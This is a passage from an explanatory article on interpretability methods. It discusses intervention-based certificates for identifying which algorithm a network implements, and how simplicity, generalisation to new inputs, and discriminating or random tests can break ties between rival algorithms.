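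Using the method on a language model raises other problems. Each certificate covers interventions on a single image, not a whole distribution of inputs. The networks also had one unit for each digit by design, so the team knew the alignment. The team notes that for a variable spread over many units, researchers would first have to learn an alignment, and any mistake in it would carry over to the certificate.

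The tolerance of 0.05 allows small errors on every intervention, but it doesn't help with a readable algorithm that is right on most swaps and completely wrong on a few. The method therefore can't yet replace a graded score.

### What can break a tie?

We might prefer algorithm A because it is simpler, with two logical operations to B's three. Statisticians formalize this preference with measures such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which combine a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Méloux and colleagues class these as observational measures, which can all fail to distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs. A and B fit the ordinary outputs equally well, so the penalty would favor A even for the network built to carry out B.

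The result also depends on what counts as a single step. If a threshold counts as one, the rule "output 1 when o1 + o2 + 2·o3 is at least 2" is simpler than either algorithm, but it has no intermediate variables, so we can't learn anything about them from it.

Simplicity is still useful for removing unnecessary detail. As Pîslar and colleagues point out, infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because we can always add steps that do nothing. If two descriptions make the same predictions about everything we care about, it is sensible to choose the simpler one, but its simplicity isn't evidence that the network follows it.

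An algorithm that predicts correctly on new inputs is useful for forecasting what the network will do on similar inputs. But such accuracy can't break a tie between rivals such as A and B, which always give the same output when no swap is made.

New inputs also have to break the patterns in the old ones. In the digit experiment, descriptions based on shape and on color tied on new images of the same kind. But for the networks that had learned to read color, the description based on shape was off by more than 0.05 on 32% of the interventions that cost at most 1. Researchers who plan to test on new inputs should therefore state which patterns those inputs break.

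**Tests designed to separate the rivals** give the most direct evidence about which is better. Statisticians were designing experiments to discriminate between rival models in the 1960s, as Khanzadeh and colleagues note. In their digit experiment, the interventions needed for a certificate had an average total cost of 4.0 when the procedure chose the lowest-cost ones that separated the candidates, and 33.9 when it chose at random.

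A win on these tests shows only that one algorithm predicts better than the other where they disagree. Random tests are better at revealing a mistake that all the rivals share. In the networks that bypassed a unit, random testing from the start ruled out all the candidates in 97% of runs, far more often than 20 random tests added at the end. A researcher who can run only a limited number of tests should therefore make some of them random, and report their results separately from those on discriminating pairs.
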